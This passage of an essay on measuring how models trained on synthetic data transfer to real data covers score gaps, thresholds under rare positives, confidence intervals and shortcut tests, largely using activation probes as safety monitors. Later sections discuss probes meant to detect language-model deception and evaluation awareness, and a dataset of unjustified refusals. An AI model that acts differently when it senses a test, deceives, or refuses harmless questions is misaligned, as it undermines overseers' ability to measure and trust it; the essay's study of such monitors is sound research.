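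Adding all the synthetic scans to all the real ones raised the share of microbleeds found from 85.4% to 87.7%, but Dice fell to 0.656 and false positives rose to 1.788 per scan. Mixing worked better in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija, 2025), which trained detectors to find pallets in a warehouse using up to 160 photographs and 500 rendered images. On photographs like the training ones, the best detector trained only on renderings did slightly better than one trained on 16 photographs. Adding renderings to those 16 photographs clearly helped, but the benefit shrank as more photographs were used. The smallest mixture in the microbleed study already contained 40 real scans, so it may have missed the range in which synthetic data help most.

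### The absolute gap and the share retained

If the synthetic-trained model scores $s$ and the real-trained reference scores $r$ on a measure where higher is better, the absolute gap is $r-s$ and the share retained is $s/r$. In the microbleed study, the gap in Dice is 0.112 and the share retained is 83.7%.

The absolute gap and the share of the reference score retained can rank results differently. If the reference scores 0.90 on one task and the synthetic-trained model scores 0.80, the gap is 0.10 and the share retained is 89%. If the scores on a second task are 0.30 and 0.22, the gap is smaller, at 0.08, but the share retained is only 73%. Someone comparing two generators could make either one look better by choosing the measure.

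The share has further weaknesses. It depends on whether we count successes or errors: a model that is right 97% of the time retains 98% of a reference's 99% accuracy, but makes three times as many mistakes. For false positives the ratio runs the other way, and the 125% in the microbleed study is a loss. It also ignores the score that a model would get by guessing. An AUROC of 0.75 is 79% of a reference's 0.95, but guessing gives 0.5, or 53%. A better version subtracts the baseline $b$ from both scores,

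$$\frac{s-b}{r-b},$$

which gives 0.25/0.45, or 56%.

Ratios can also make a poor model look good because its score has little room to fall. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of image models for examining tissue, includes such a ratio in its combined index. CLIP came last on familiar data in five of six datasets, yet placed fourth and second on the index. Reporting the two raw scores avoids most of these problems, since readers can calculate the gap or the ratio from them.

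### Training and testing on every dataset

A developer with several real datasets can compare more than one pair of scores. In *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) train the same detector separately on each dataset and test every version on all of them. They first keep only the kinds of object that are labeled in every dataset, and they use equally large training sets so that size doesn't affect the results.

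Their example uses two datasets of real driving images, KITTI and BDD100K, and Virtual KITTI, which contains rendered imitations of scenes from KITTI. The figures are average precision for detecting vehicles, the single-class version of mAP@50.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.985 | 0.256 | 0.759 |
| BDD100K | 0.642 | 0.712 | 0.885 |
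| Virtual KITTI | 0.618 | 0.365 | 0.936 |

Each column compares training sets on the same test images. On KITTI, the detector trained on the rendered imitation scored 0.618, far below the 0.985 of the detector trained on KITTI but close to the 0.642 of the one trained on BDD100K. On BDD100K, it scored 0.365, higher than the KITTI-trained detector's 0.256. A developer with no images from where the detector will be used would learn more from the comparisons with detectors trained on a different real dataset than from the 0.985, because the alternative to synthetic data is usually real data that someone else collected.

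Song and colleagues then divide each score in a row by the detector's score on its own kind of data. Virtual KITTI to KITTI becomes 0.618/0.936, or 0.66, and BDD100K to Virtual KITTI becomes 0.885/0.712, or 1.24. They suggest that a ratio above 1 means the training dataset has better coverage or quality than the test dataset. A simpler explanation for the 1.24 is that BDD100K is a hard test set. Even a detector trained on it scores only 0.712, and dividing by that low score inflates the ratio.

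Dividing down the columns removes the effect of the test set's difficulty. The BDD100K detector's 0.885 is then 95% of the 0.936 achieved by a detector trained on Virtual KITTI, so it did slightly worse than the reference. The choice also affects the realism score that Song and colleagues give Virtual KITTI. That score, 0.49, is a weighted average in which BDD100K counts for 62% and KITTI for 38%, even though Virtual KITTI imitates KITTI. Those weights are largely due to the inflated 1.24.

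### When the ranking survives and the decisions don't

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUROC does not reflect whether the scores are accurate probabilities or whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. AUROC can also stay the same while the threshold becomes useless, as in the earlier example of the halved scores.

The chest X-ray study measured such a failure, though it used no synthetic data. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.974 on the official test images. The researchers had set the threshold on held-out patients from the training collection, and at that threshold the model detected 99.6% of pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 62.6% of healthy children. The healthy images also differed most between the training collection and the test set, and a classifier could tell the two groups of healthy images apart with an AUROC of 0.898.

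Comparing models at a fixed threshold can show a gain that isn't real. In one experiment in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the share of people with diabetes rose from 21% in the training data to almost 50% in the test data. At a threshold of 0.5, a new method seemed to beat the ordinary one on F1 because it gave everyone higher probabilities. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) and the true positive rate $T$ as $2PT/(P+T)$. With properly chosen thresholds, none of the eight significant gains across the experiments remained significant. A synthetic-trained model and its real-trained reference also need separately chosen thresholds, because otherwise the difference in their scores may come more from the thresholds than from the models.

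Calibration can fail in the same way. Vangala and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. They tried to reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on the validation data. The average error on the test set fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error increased in 9 of 26 runs.

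More training data may not help either. *PRISM* found that adding labelled examples from the training source improved calibration on the target when the classifier transferred well and worsened it when the classifier didn't. If a model scores poorly on real data and the developer responds by generating ten times as much synthetic data, the new model could be just as inaccurate but more confident.

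### How rare positives change the precision

The best high-stakes probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. How many of its alarms would be correct depends on how common such cases are. If a share $\pi$ of all conversations is positive, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a balanced test set, precision is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.01), or about 98%. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then 100 out of 100,000 are, and the probe flags 43 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 43 of the 1,042 flagged conversations are high-stakes, so precision is about 4%.

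The probe is the same in both calculations. If its true positive rate stayed at 43%, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.043%, or one in 2,300 harmless conversations, for half of its alarms to be correct at the lower prevalence.

A developer who reports precision or F1 from a balanced test set should therefore recalculate it for the expected prevalence. The same applies to AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against the true positive rate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced set, but would be excellent if one case in 1,000 were positive.

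### Setting a threshold without real labels

When positives are rare, a developer can choose the threshold by the share of unlabelled conversations it flags, as described earlier. Those conversations have to come from the service itself, because harmless text from elsewhere can score quite differently. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that one detector's thresholds, set on a curated collection to flag 5% of harmless prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts.

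If positives are common, the developer can set the threshold so that the share of cases flagged matches the estimated share of positives. Vangala and colleagues tried this on the chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 0.787 with the threshold chosen on validation data, 0.863 with the threshold that matched the assumed share of pneumonia cases, and 0.870 with the best threshold in hindsight. Matching the assumed share therefore closed 92% of the gap between the validation threshold and the best one, without using any test labels. The method needs a credible estimate of prevalence. If a developer assumes 1% when the true figure is 0.1%, a monitor would flag ten times too many conversations. Even with the right figure, the method produces as many false alarms as misses, which may not be the balance a developer wants.

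#### Estimating the prevalence

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main ways to estimate the prevalence from unlabelled data. One uses the confusion matrix, meaning the rates at which the model mistakes each class for the other. If the model flags a share $q$ of real cases, then $q = \pi t + (1-\pi)f$, and so

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

The other way is expectation-maximisation. The developer guesses a prevalence, adjusts every predicted probability to fit it, uses the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

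Both methods assume that the two datasets differ only by label shift, which *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls prevalence shift. Synthetic data usually break this assumption, and when positives are rare, even a small violation can cause a large relative error in the estimate. Suppose a developer measures $t=0.43$ and $f=0.01$ on synthetic data, and one real conversation in 1,000 is positive. If both rates hold on real data, the formula correctly returns 0.1%. If the false positive rate on real data is 1.2% instead, the formula returns almost 0.6%.

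Once the prevalence is known, correcting the probabilities is easy under the same assumption. The developer multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the real prior odds to the synthetic ones:

$$\frac{p_R}{1-p_R} = \frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\cdot\frac{\pi_R/(1-\pi_R)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}.$$

A monitor trained on a balanced set might give a conversation a 90% chance of being risky, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one real conversation in 1,000 is risky, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

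#### Moving a threshold to new data

Another idea is to align the two sets of scores, for example by setting the threshold at the same percentile of the real scores as it had in the validation scores. *Lev-3B* (2026) tested this with a model that detects anomalies in computer logs. On logs from an unfamiliar system, a plain threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 43.32%. The threshold that had worked best on the familiar systems gave 28.37%, and shifting it to match the new scores reduced F1 to 18.20%. Aligning the scores changes how many cases the model flags, but it doesn't help if the model ranks the new cases badly. It also makes the model flag too many or too few cases if anomalies are rarer or more common on the new system.

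Thresholds with a wide safety margin can still hold after some shift in the data. *CARE* (2026) sets thresholds to limit how often medical summaries leave out important information. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other. The failure rates on the original datasets had been well below the limit, which left room for the change. But the transferred thresholds were inefficient, and the paper recommends setting them again for each new domain.

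*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, when inputs and labels shift together, a developer must either measure how a threshold performs on the target or justify it with a further assumption. Measuring requires labels from the target. For the final test, the developer should fix the threshold first and report both rates at that threshold. A figure such as "43% at a 1% false positive rate" normally comes from the test set's own curve, so the threshold was in effect chosen using the test labels. The figure shows what the model's ranking could achieve with that threshold, but the threshold the developer actually uses may do worse.

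### Uncertainty from the test examples

One of the six test sets for the high-stakes probes has 86 examples, half of them negative. With 43 negatives, the smallest false positive rate above zero is 1/43, or 2.3%, so the set is too small to measure performance at a 1% false positive rate. In practice, the "1%" threshold sits just above the highest-scoring negative, so the result depends on a single conversation.

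Seeing no false alarms isn't much reassurance either. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 6.7% still has a 5% chance of flagging none of 43 negatives. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 299 negatives with no false alarms. Estimating a 1% rate to within about 0.6 percentage points takes 1,000 negatives.

For most measures, the bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a special formula. The developer draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. With 618 chest X-rays, Vangala and colleagues got intervals of about ±0.02 around each AUROC. The AUROCs of their eight pretrained architectures spanned only 0.026, so most of the ranking could be luck.

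The units drawn have to be independent. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a paper on robots, advises drawing whole episodes because neighbouring steps belong to the same run. For conversations the unit would be the user, and for microbleeds the patient.

Two models can differ in performance even when the intervals for their scores overlap. In the microbleed study, the intervals for Dice overlap between 0.621 and 0.641, but treating the two scores as independent gives the difference of 0.112 a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The true interval is probably narrower, since both networks marked the same scans and a difficult scan tends to lower both scores. By the same calculation, the difference of 0.29 false positives per scan has an interval from about −0.24 to 0.81. The drop in Dice is therefore fairly well established,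 but the rise in false positives could be due to chance. A developer with the individual results can get a better interval by bootstrapping the difference directly, using the same scans for both models in every draw.

### Uncertainty from training

Training the same model again with another random seed gives a different score. Bay and colleagues trained every pallet detector ten times. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the mean is

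$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{0.975,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in $s$. With 16 real photographs, the mean score was 0.643 and the standard deviation 0.024. For ten runs $t$ is 2.26, so the interval is ±0.017. With three runs, as in the high-stakes probe study, $t$ is 4.30, and the same standard deviation would give ±0.060.

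This interval is for the average of many training runs, but a developer deploys one trained model, whose score would typically differ from that average by 0.024. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of test images, of which there were only 20. The detectors might rank differently on another 20 photographs, no matter how many seeds the researchers used. The researchers therefore call the differences between detectors descriptive, and some of these differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

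The choice of training examples adds variation that changing the seed doesn't capture. Bay and colleagues used the same images in every run. Checkervarty drew a new sample of synthetic conversations eight times for each training set size, so the spread between those runs includes the effect of which conversations the probe was trained on. It doesn't include the effect of using a different generator or prompt, which a developer can only learn by trying several.

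### Uncertainty from the choice of datasets

The remaining uncertainty comes from which real datasets the researcher happened to test on. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes had AUROCs of 0.969, 0.980, 0.964 and 0.820 on four datasets, with a mean of 0.933. If we treat the four datasets as fixed and only their examples as sampled, the usual sampling-error formula gives an interval of about ±0.013.

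That interval doesn't apply to a fifth dataset. For a claim about datasets of this kind, each dataset counts as one observation. The standard deviation of the four AUROCs is 0.076, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.038. With four observations, $t$ is 3.18, so the interval is 0.933 ± 0.12, about nine times as wide. It runs from 0.81 to 1.05, and since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the formula is only a rough guide. The formula also treats the four datasets as a random sample of possible datasets, but researchers generally use the ones they can get. Adding more examples from the same four datasets would not narrow the interval much.

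Almost all of this width comes from the 0.820 for ToolACE, the conversations in which a model uses software tools. Without it, the mean is 0.971 and the interval is ±0.020. Leaving it out is reasonable because ToolACE is itself synthetic, but a developer has to make that decision before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the exclusion becomes another way to choose the best result.

The mean of 0.933 isn't close to the score on any of the four datasets. Readers can expect a score nearer 0.98 on medical reports, where the probe puts 2% of pairs in the wrong order, and nearer 0.82 on tool use, where it puts 18% in the wrong order. They need the score for each dataset so they can find the one most like their own. They also need the worst score beside the mean, because an average can hide a severe failure, as it did for the Gemini probe that missed 87.88% of harmful requests in very long prompts.

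The same applies to groups within a dataset. The microbleed detector trained on synthetic data found 60% of the smallest microbleeds, compared with 68% for the reference. It found 78% of the largest, which should be the easiest to detect, compared with 95% for the reference.

A worst score needs its own confidence interval because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. The set of 86 examples could easily have come last by chance, since sampling error alone typically moves its AUROC by about 0.02. ToolACE has 734 examples and scored 0.14 below the next lowest set, far more than chance would explain.

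## What a transfer result shows about its cause

ToolACE was by far the hardest of the four datasets for Checkervarty's high-stakes probes, but the score alone doesn't explain why. The generators may have written too few conversations in which a model uses software tools, or made them unrealistic. GPT-4o may have labelled the stakes in ToolACE by a different rule from the one in the generators' prompts. Or the probe may be unable to detect high stakes in such conversations, whatever data it is trained on. Generating more tool conversations would help in the first case but not in the last.

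Three experiments can tell these causes apart. The table shows what a developer would expect if there were only one cause. "Rendering" means the way the generator presents the right kind of example, such as the texture of an image or the wording of a conversation.

| Cause of the low score | Train the same model on real examples from the test source | Relabel test examples by the generator's rules | Add synthetic examples of the kinds the model gets wrong |
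|---|---|---|---|
| Missing kinds of example | High score | No change | Score rises |
| Unrealistic rendering | High score | No change | Little change |
| Different labels | High score | Score rises | Little change |
| Weak model | Low score | No change | Little change |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so the three experiments together separate every pair of causes. In practice, several causes often act at once, and each experiment then recovers only part of the loss. A low score after training on real examples can also result from having too few of them or from noisy labels.

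### Holding the content fixed

Vision researchers call the first two causes the content gap and the appearance gap. *Automating 3D Dataset Generation with Neural Radiance Fields* (2025) defines the content gap as a lack of real-world variety in objects and environments, and the appearance gap as a lack of realism in the pixels. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends breaking the real-world score down by condition to look for missing content. If the failures cluster on objects or layouts that the training data lacked, the content gap is the likely cause.

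A developer can isolate the effect of appearance by changing it while keeping everything else the same. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for cameras that track people and robots in warehouses, hospitals and shops. A generative model redraws simulated video in another visual style but leaves the objects, cameras and labels where they were. Any difference in a tracker's score between the two versions must then come from appearance.

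*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) rebuilds recorded driving scenes in a simulator. Detectors trained on real images scored only 47.5–57.6% as high on the rebuilt frames as on the matching real ones. Missing content can't explain much of that loss, since the rebuilt scenes are meant to contain the same objects. The loss could still come from rendering or from misplaced objects, because the reconstruction puts some things in slightly the wrong place.

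*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to make 300 chest X-rays, half of them meant to show pneumonia, and trained a classifier on 220. The raw images carried a watermark and showed more of the body than a real chest X-ray does. Cropping off the bottom 30% raised the AUROC on one real collection from 0.643 to 0.792. The generated patients were the same before and after, so a lack of variety among them can't explain the difference. A classifier trained on equally many real X-rays scored 0.845, so cropping alone closed about three quarters of the gap. On a second collection, cropping raised the AUROC only from 0.865 to 0.877.

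A remedy can reduce a transfer gap without showing what caused it. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) attributes a gap of 35.45% on one dataset to limited realism, the difficulty of simulating how hands hold things, and too little variety in the surroundings. Adapting the detector to unlabelled real images cut the gap to 12.00%, and adding a few real labels cut it to 1.11%. Adaptation responds to every difference between the two sets of images at once, so these figures don't show how much each of the three causes contributed.

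### Finding several causes in one dataset

Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, had to find the causes of a low score one by one. They entered a contest for detecting road users with LiDAR, a laser scanner that records a scene as a cloud of points. Entrants could train only on simulated copies ("twins") of two real intersections, but could use real frames for validation and statistics. Chen and Kuo compared the twins with those frames and found every kind of data problem in the table above.

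- *Missing kinds.* The twins contained no walking pedestrians. They also lacked bollards, bins and shrubs, and on one site's validation frames two thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian detections were on clutter of this sort.
- *Rendering.* Simulated cars were about 15% too short and had half as many points as real cars at the same distance.
- *Labels.* The real annotators drew looser boxes and included the rider in a bicycle's box. In one set of validation frames, a third of the boxes labelled "person" were the size of a bicycle.

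Rebuilding the simulated objects at their real size and density, without adding new kinds of object, raised one detector's average precision for cars from 0.557 to 0.623. In the same frames, 21% of the labelled cars contained no laser points, so no detector could have found them, however well trained.

The contest's measure of realism would not have revealed these problems. Chen and Kuo raised their realism score from 0.589 to 0.947 by matching how many points fell in each small region of space. Two sets of real frames score 0.949 against each other, so Chen and Kuo's frames were almost perfectly realistic by this measure, although the matching step did not model any objects.

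### The coverage study

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty wanted to know how many generated conversations a probe needs, but the design also separates coverage from rendering. The study covers three concepts:

- *High-stakes:* whether the situation could have serious consequences.
- *Harmful:* whether the assistant's reply could hurt someone.
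- *Instruction:* whether the reply does what the user asked.

The first two concepts have four evaluation datasets each and the third has six, with 6,462 conversations in all. Each of the six instruction datasets covers a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or answering the previous question again.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. The general prompt gave them only a definition of the concept and one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation, one kind per dataset. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations and used the score on real development conversations to decide when to stop each training run. Some of the "real" data is artificial, because ToolACE is synthetic and some of the other datasets contain template refusals or replies that a language model rewrote.

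The *ceiling* is the cross-validated reference described earlier, obtained by training the same type of probe on the evaluation data. The other AUROCs below are averages over the four generators, calculated from the published figures for 590 training conversations.

| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22 |
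| Harmful | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 164 |

The last column comes from fitting a curve to the AUROC $A$ after training on $n$ conversations:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

The curve starts at $L$ and approaches the level $U$, and $k$ sets how steeply it climbs. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain. If $L$ is 0.60, $U$ is 0.90, $m$ is 20 and $k$ is 1, the AUROC is 0.75 after 20 conversations and 0.84 after 80. Instruction probes needed about seven times as much data as the others to make half of their eventual gain.

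#### Three coverage statistics

One explanation is that each kind of instruction failure is hard to learn. Another is that learning one kind doesn't help with the rest, so the probe has to learn all six separately. To find out which, Checkervarty trained probes for each evaluation dataset on three sets of conversations: only the matching kind, all kinds mixed, and all kinds except the matching one.

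- $R$ is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the matching kind alone. It is about 1 if any kind will do, and about equal to the number of kinds if only the matching one helps.
- $G$ is the gain in AUROC from the set without the matching kind, as a share of the gain from the mixed set.
- $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same training set. It needs no evaluation data.

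One of the instruction datasets tests what Checkervarty calls context drift. The user asks a health question about one document and then supplies a new document, and the bad reply repeats the first answer. With generated conversations of this kind alone, the median half-gain size was 44. If the probe had learned nothing from the other five kinds, an evenly mixed set would have needed 6 × 44 = 264 conversations to supply as many of the right kind. It needed 173. The median of the individual ratios gives $R = 4.3$, which differs from 173/44 because a median of ratios needn't equal the ratio of the medians. $G$ was 0.79, so the probe did eventually learn from the other kinds most of what it learned from the full mix, but slowly.

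A developer can estimate $R$ from $T$ before seeing any real traffic. With $K$ kinds, the estimate is a straight line that gives 1 when transfer is perfect ($T=1$) and $K$ when it is at chance ($T=0.5$):

$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

For context drift, $T$ was 0.69, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.31 = 4.1, close to the measured ratio of 4.3. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 8 of the 13 datasets with generated conversations and 12 of the 14 with real ones. But for another kind of context drift, it gave 3.1 when the measured ratio was 32.

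#### Coverage and rendering

The next table gives the medians for each concept. The "real" rows repeat the experiment with conversations from the development sets.

| Concept and training data | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixed | $R$ | $G$ | $T$ | Level, matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
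| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Any single kind of conversation was quick to learn under all three concepts. The concepts differed mainly in how much training on one kind improved results on the others. With generated data, the half-gain size for mixed instruction data was about ten times that of the other concepts, but only 1.6 times as large when the data contained just the matching kind. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap with generated conversations and 66% with real ones.

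The last column shows the effect of rendering. Probes trained on real conversations of the matching kind reached 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated ones levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96. The generated conversations were also of the matching kind, so missing kinds can't explain the gap, and more generated data would hardly have narrowed it. Checkervarty attributes the gap to how the generators wrote that kind of conversation. That is probably mostly right, but the real training conversations also came from the same source as the test set and shared its labelling rule and quirks. A probe could use those quirks to reach 1.00, and a generator that had never seen the source couldn't have reproduced them.

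For ToolACE, these results rule out two of the four causes. The synthetic data wasn't missing tool conversations, because the detailed prompt asked for them, and the probe wasn't too weak, because probes trained on ToolACE's own development examples did very well. The remaining causes are rendering and labels. A language model that audited the labels rejected about a fifth of the contested ToolACE examples, so I would not attribute the whole loss to rendering.

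Three concepts are too few to establish why instruction probes need more data. Instruction differs from the other two in several ways. For example, the probe must compare the reply with the request, and Checkervarty chose the datasets so that each shows a separate failure. Either difference might keep the kinds from helping each other. Within a single concept, $T$ did not predict which datasets would need more data. The half-gain sizes are also rough, and for about a third of the curves the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. The ordering of the three concepts is better supported because it also held for three smaller probe models and for real conversations.

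### Testing for shortcuts

A model that scores well on real data may have learned the intended concept, or it may rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in both the synthetic and the real data. To tell these apart, the developer needs examples in which the cue and the concept point to different answers.

#### Paired examples

Three of the four harmful datasets and all six instruction datasets consist of pairs with the same prompt but one positive and one negative reply. A probe that used only the topic of the prompt would give both members of a pair the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The fourth harmful dataset has no such pairs, and the audit found that some of its labels reflected the user's request instead of the assistant's reply.

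Pairing examples by prompt does not remove cues in the reply. In the dataset of unjustified refusals, every negative reply is a template. A probe trained on real examples from this dataset performed near chance on all the other instruction datasets, as expected if it had learned to recognise the template.

Researchers can also keep the reply fixed and vary the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains deception probes on the same factual statement after either an honest or a dishonest instruction. It leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't just check whether the fact is true. For images, *SFLD* (2025) pairs photographs with generated copies that show the same content, so a detector can't identify the generated ones by their subjects.

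#### Crossing the cue with the concept

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests probes that are meant to show whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. But benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so a probe can learn to detect the format instead of the purpose. Devbunova therefore built prompts with all four combinations of purpose and format, for example by rewriting ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions. The figures show how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

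| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way had learned only the format, but it would have scored nearly perfectly if tested only on more benchmarks and chats.

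Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for that is weaker because the probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. All the casual tests came from one set of dialogues, which were also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise that set. Testing the probe on a fifth collection would show which it had learned.

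#### Removing the cue

In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) used an older test for images, which removes the backgrounds to see whether a network relies on them. They trained a ResNet-50 network on renderings of ten kinds of object in front of random backgrounds. It classified 98.19% of new renderings correctly, and 96.39% when the backgrounds were removed, so it was hardly relying on them. Yet it classified only 25.04% of real photographs correctly. The test ruled out one shortcut but didn't examine the other differences between renderings and photographs. As Tang and Jia kept doubling the training set, accuracy on new renderings became nearly perfect, but accuracy on photographs almost stopped improving.

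A recent version of the test measures how strongly a model relies on a cue even when its answer doesn't change. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare an image $x$ with a copy $x'$ that lacks the cue, such as a photograph of a bird with its background replaced. If $z_c$ is the model's raw score for the class it chose, the reliance on the cue is

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x').$$

A drop in score from 6 to 2 shows that the model relies heavily on the background, even if 2 is still the highest score of any class.

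Image generators have made such edits easy. Peng, Lam and colleagues used one to erase labels and side markers from real chest X-rays, and the AUROC of an existing classifier barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967. The edited images also need checking, because the generator may add artifacts.

Researchers who don't know which cue to look for can at least plant one and test whether a training method produces a model that relies on it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise or a small square to medical images. The mark is associated with one diagnosis in the training images but is equally common in both classes in the validation and test images, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy there.

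#### Simple baselines

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained to detect malicious prompts with a classifier that counts words and short phrases. On new prompts from the datasets used to train the probes, the probes were over 98% accurate, but the classifier was usually over 95% accurate too.

A high baseline score doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. The comparison is more informative on examples with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests worded to mislead. The probes classified about 79% correctly on the aspect each request was meant to disguise, against about 62% for text-only baselines. The probes must therefore have used something those baselines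 couldn't detect, though it might be a subtler surface cue.

### What follows from a score

Success on several real datasets does not establish that a model will succeed on the next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on four benchmarks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but a median of 0.485 over all four. Similarly, a classifier trained on the generated eye images of Peng, Lam and colleagues detected retinal detachment with an AUROC of 0.963 in a public collection but 0.663 in a private one.

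That 0.663 doesn't show that training on synthetic images failed, however. A larger model trained on real images fell just as far, from 0.937 to 0.628, which suggests that the private collection is hard or differs from both training sets. (Peng, Lam and colleagues add that the image generator may have seen the public collection in its own training, which could have inflated the 0.963.)

Failure with one generator is also weak evidence that others will fail. In Checkervarty's study, instruction probes trained on 590 conversations from Nemotron averaged 0.710, while those trained on 590 from DeepSeek, generated with the same detailed prompt, averaged 0.932. With only 80 conversations, the DeepSeek probes scored 0.724. A developer who had tried only Nemotron, or had stopped at 80 conversations, could easily have concluded that synthetic data doesn't work for this concept.

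If a developer changes the generator after seeing scores on real data, the gain should be measured on a fresh test set. Chen and Kuo report the gain from each change on both validation and test frames. Corrections of systematic differences, such as the size of the trucks in one of the twins, typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain on the test frames. But a rule for adjusting the length of detected trucks at the other intersection raised average precision by 0.096 on validation and lowered it by 0.021 on the test, because it had fitted the few physical trucks in the validation frames. The gains that remained on the test frames may also be slightly too high, because the contest scored every submission on the same 50 frames and the team used those scores to confirm some of its changes.

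In one of Checkervarty's experiments, a language model read the development and evaluation files for six of the datasets and wrote five prompts for each. Training data from the best prompts matched or beat every earlier training set, and the level rose by up to 0.23. This shows that the generators can write much better training data when they have a good description, but the size of the gain needs checking on new conversations because the model had read the evaluation files.

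Wang and colleagues write that in their camera benchmark, a good result on simulated scenes shows that a system can learn from controlled geometry and labels, and a good result on the redrawn scenes shows that it is robust to a change in appearance. A good result on the real test shows transfer to the scenes in that test, which come from two warehouses with eleven cameras in total. They add that none of these results implies that a system is ready for any surveillance setting.

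### Is good transfer evidence that the model learned the concept?

One argument that a good score on real data shows a probe has learned the concept is that a shortcut can produce that score only if it is also present in the real data. Synthetic and real data differ, so most of a generator's quirks will be useless on real data. If a probe works on chats, medical notes and tool use, it is more likely to be detecting the concept than a cue that happens to fit all three. On this view, *Structured but Silent* is further evidence, because its probes did better than text-only baselines when the surface cues were misleading.

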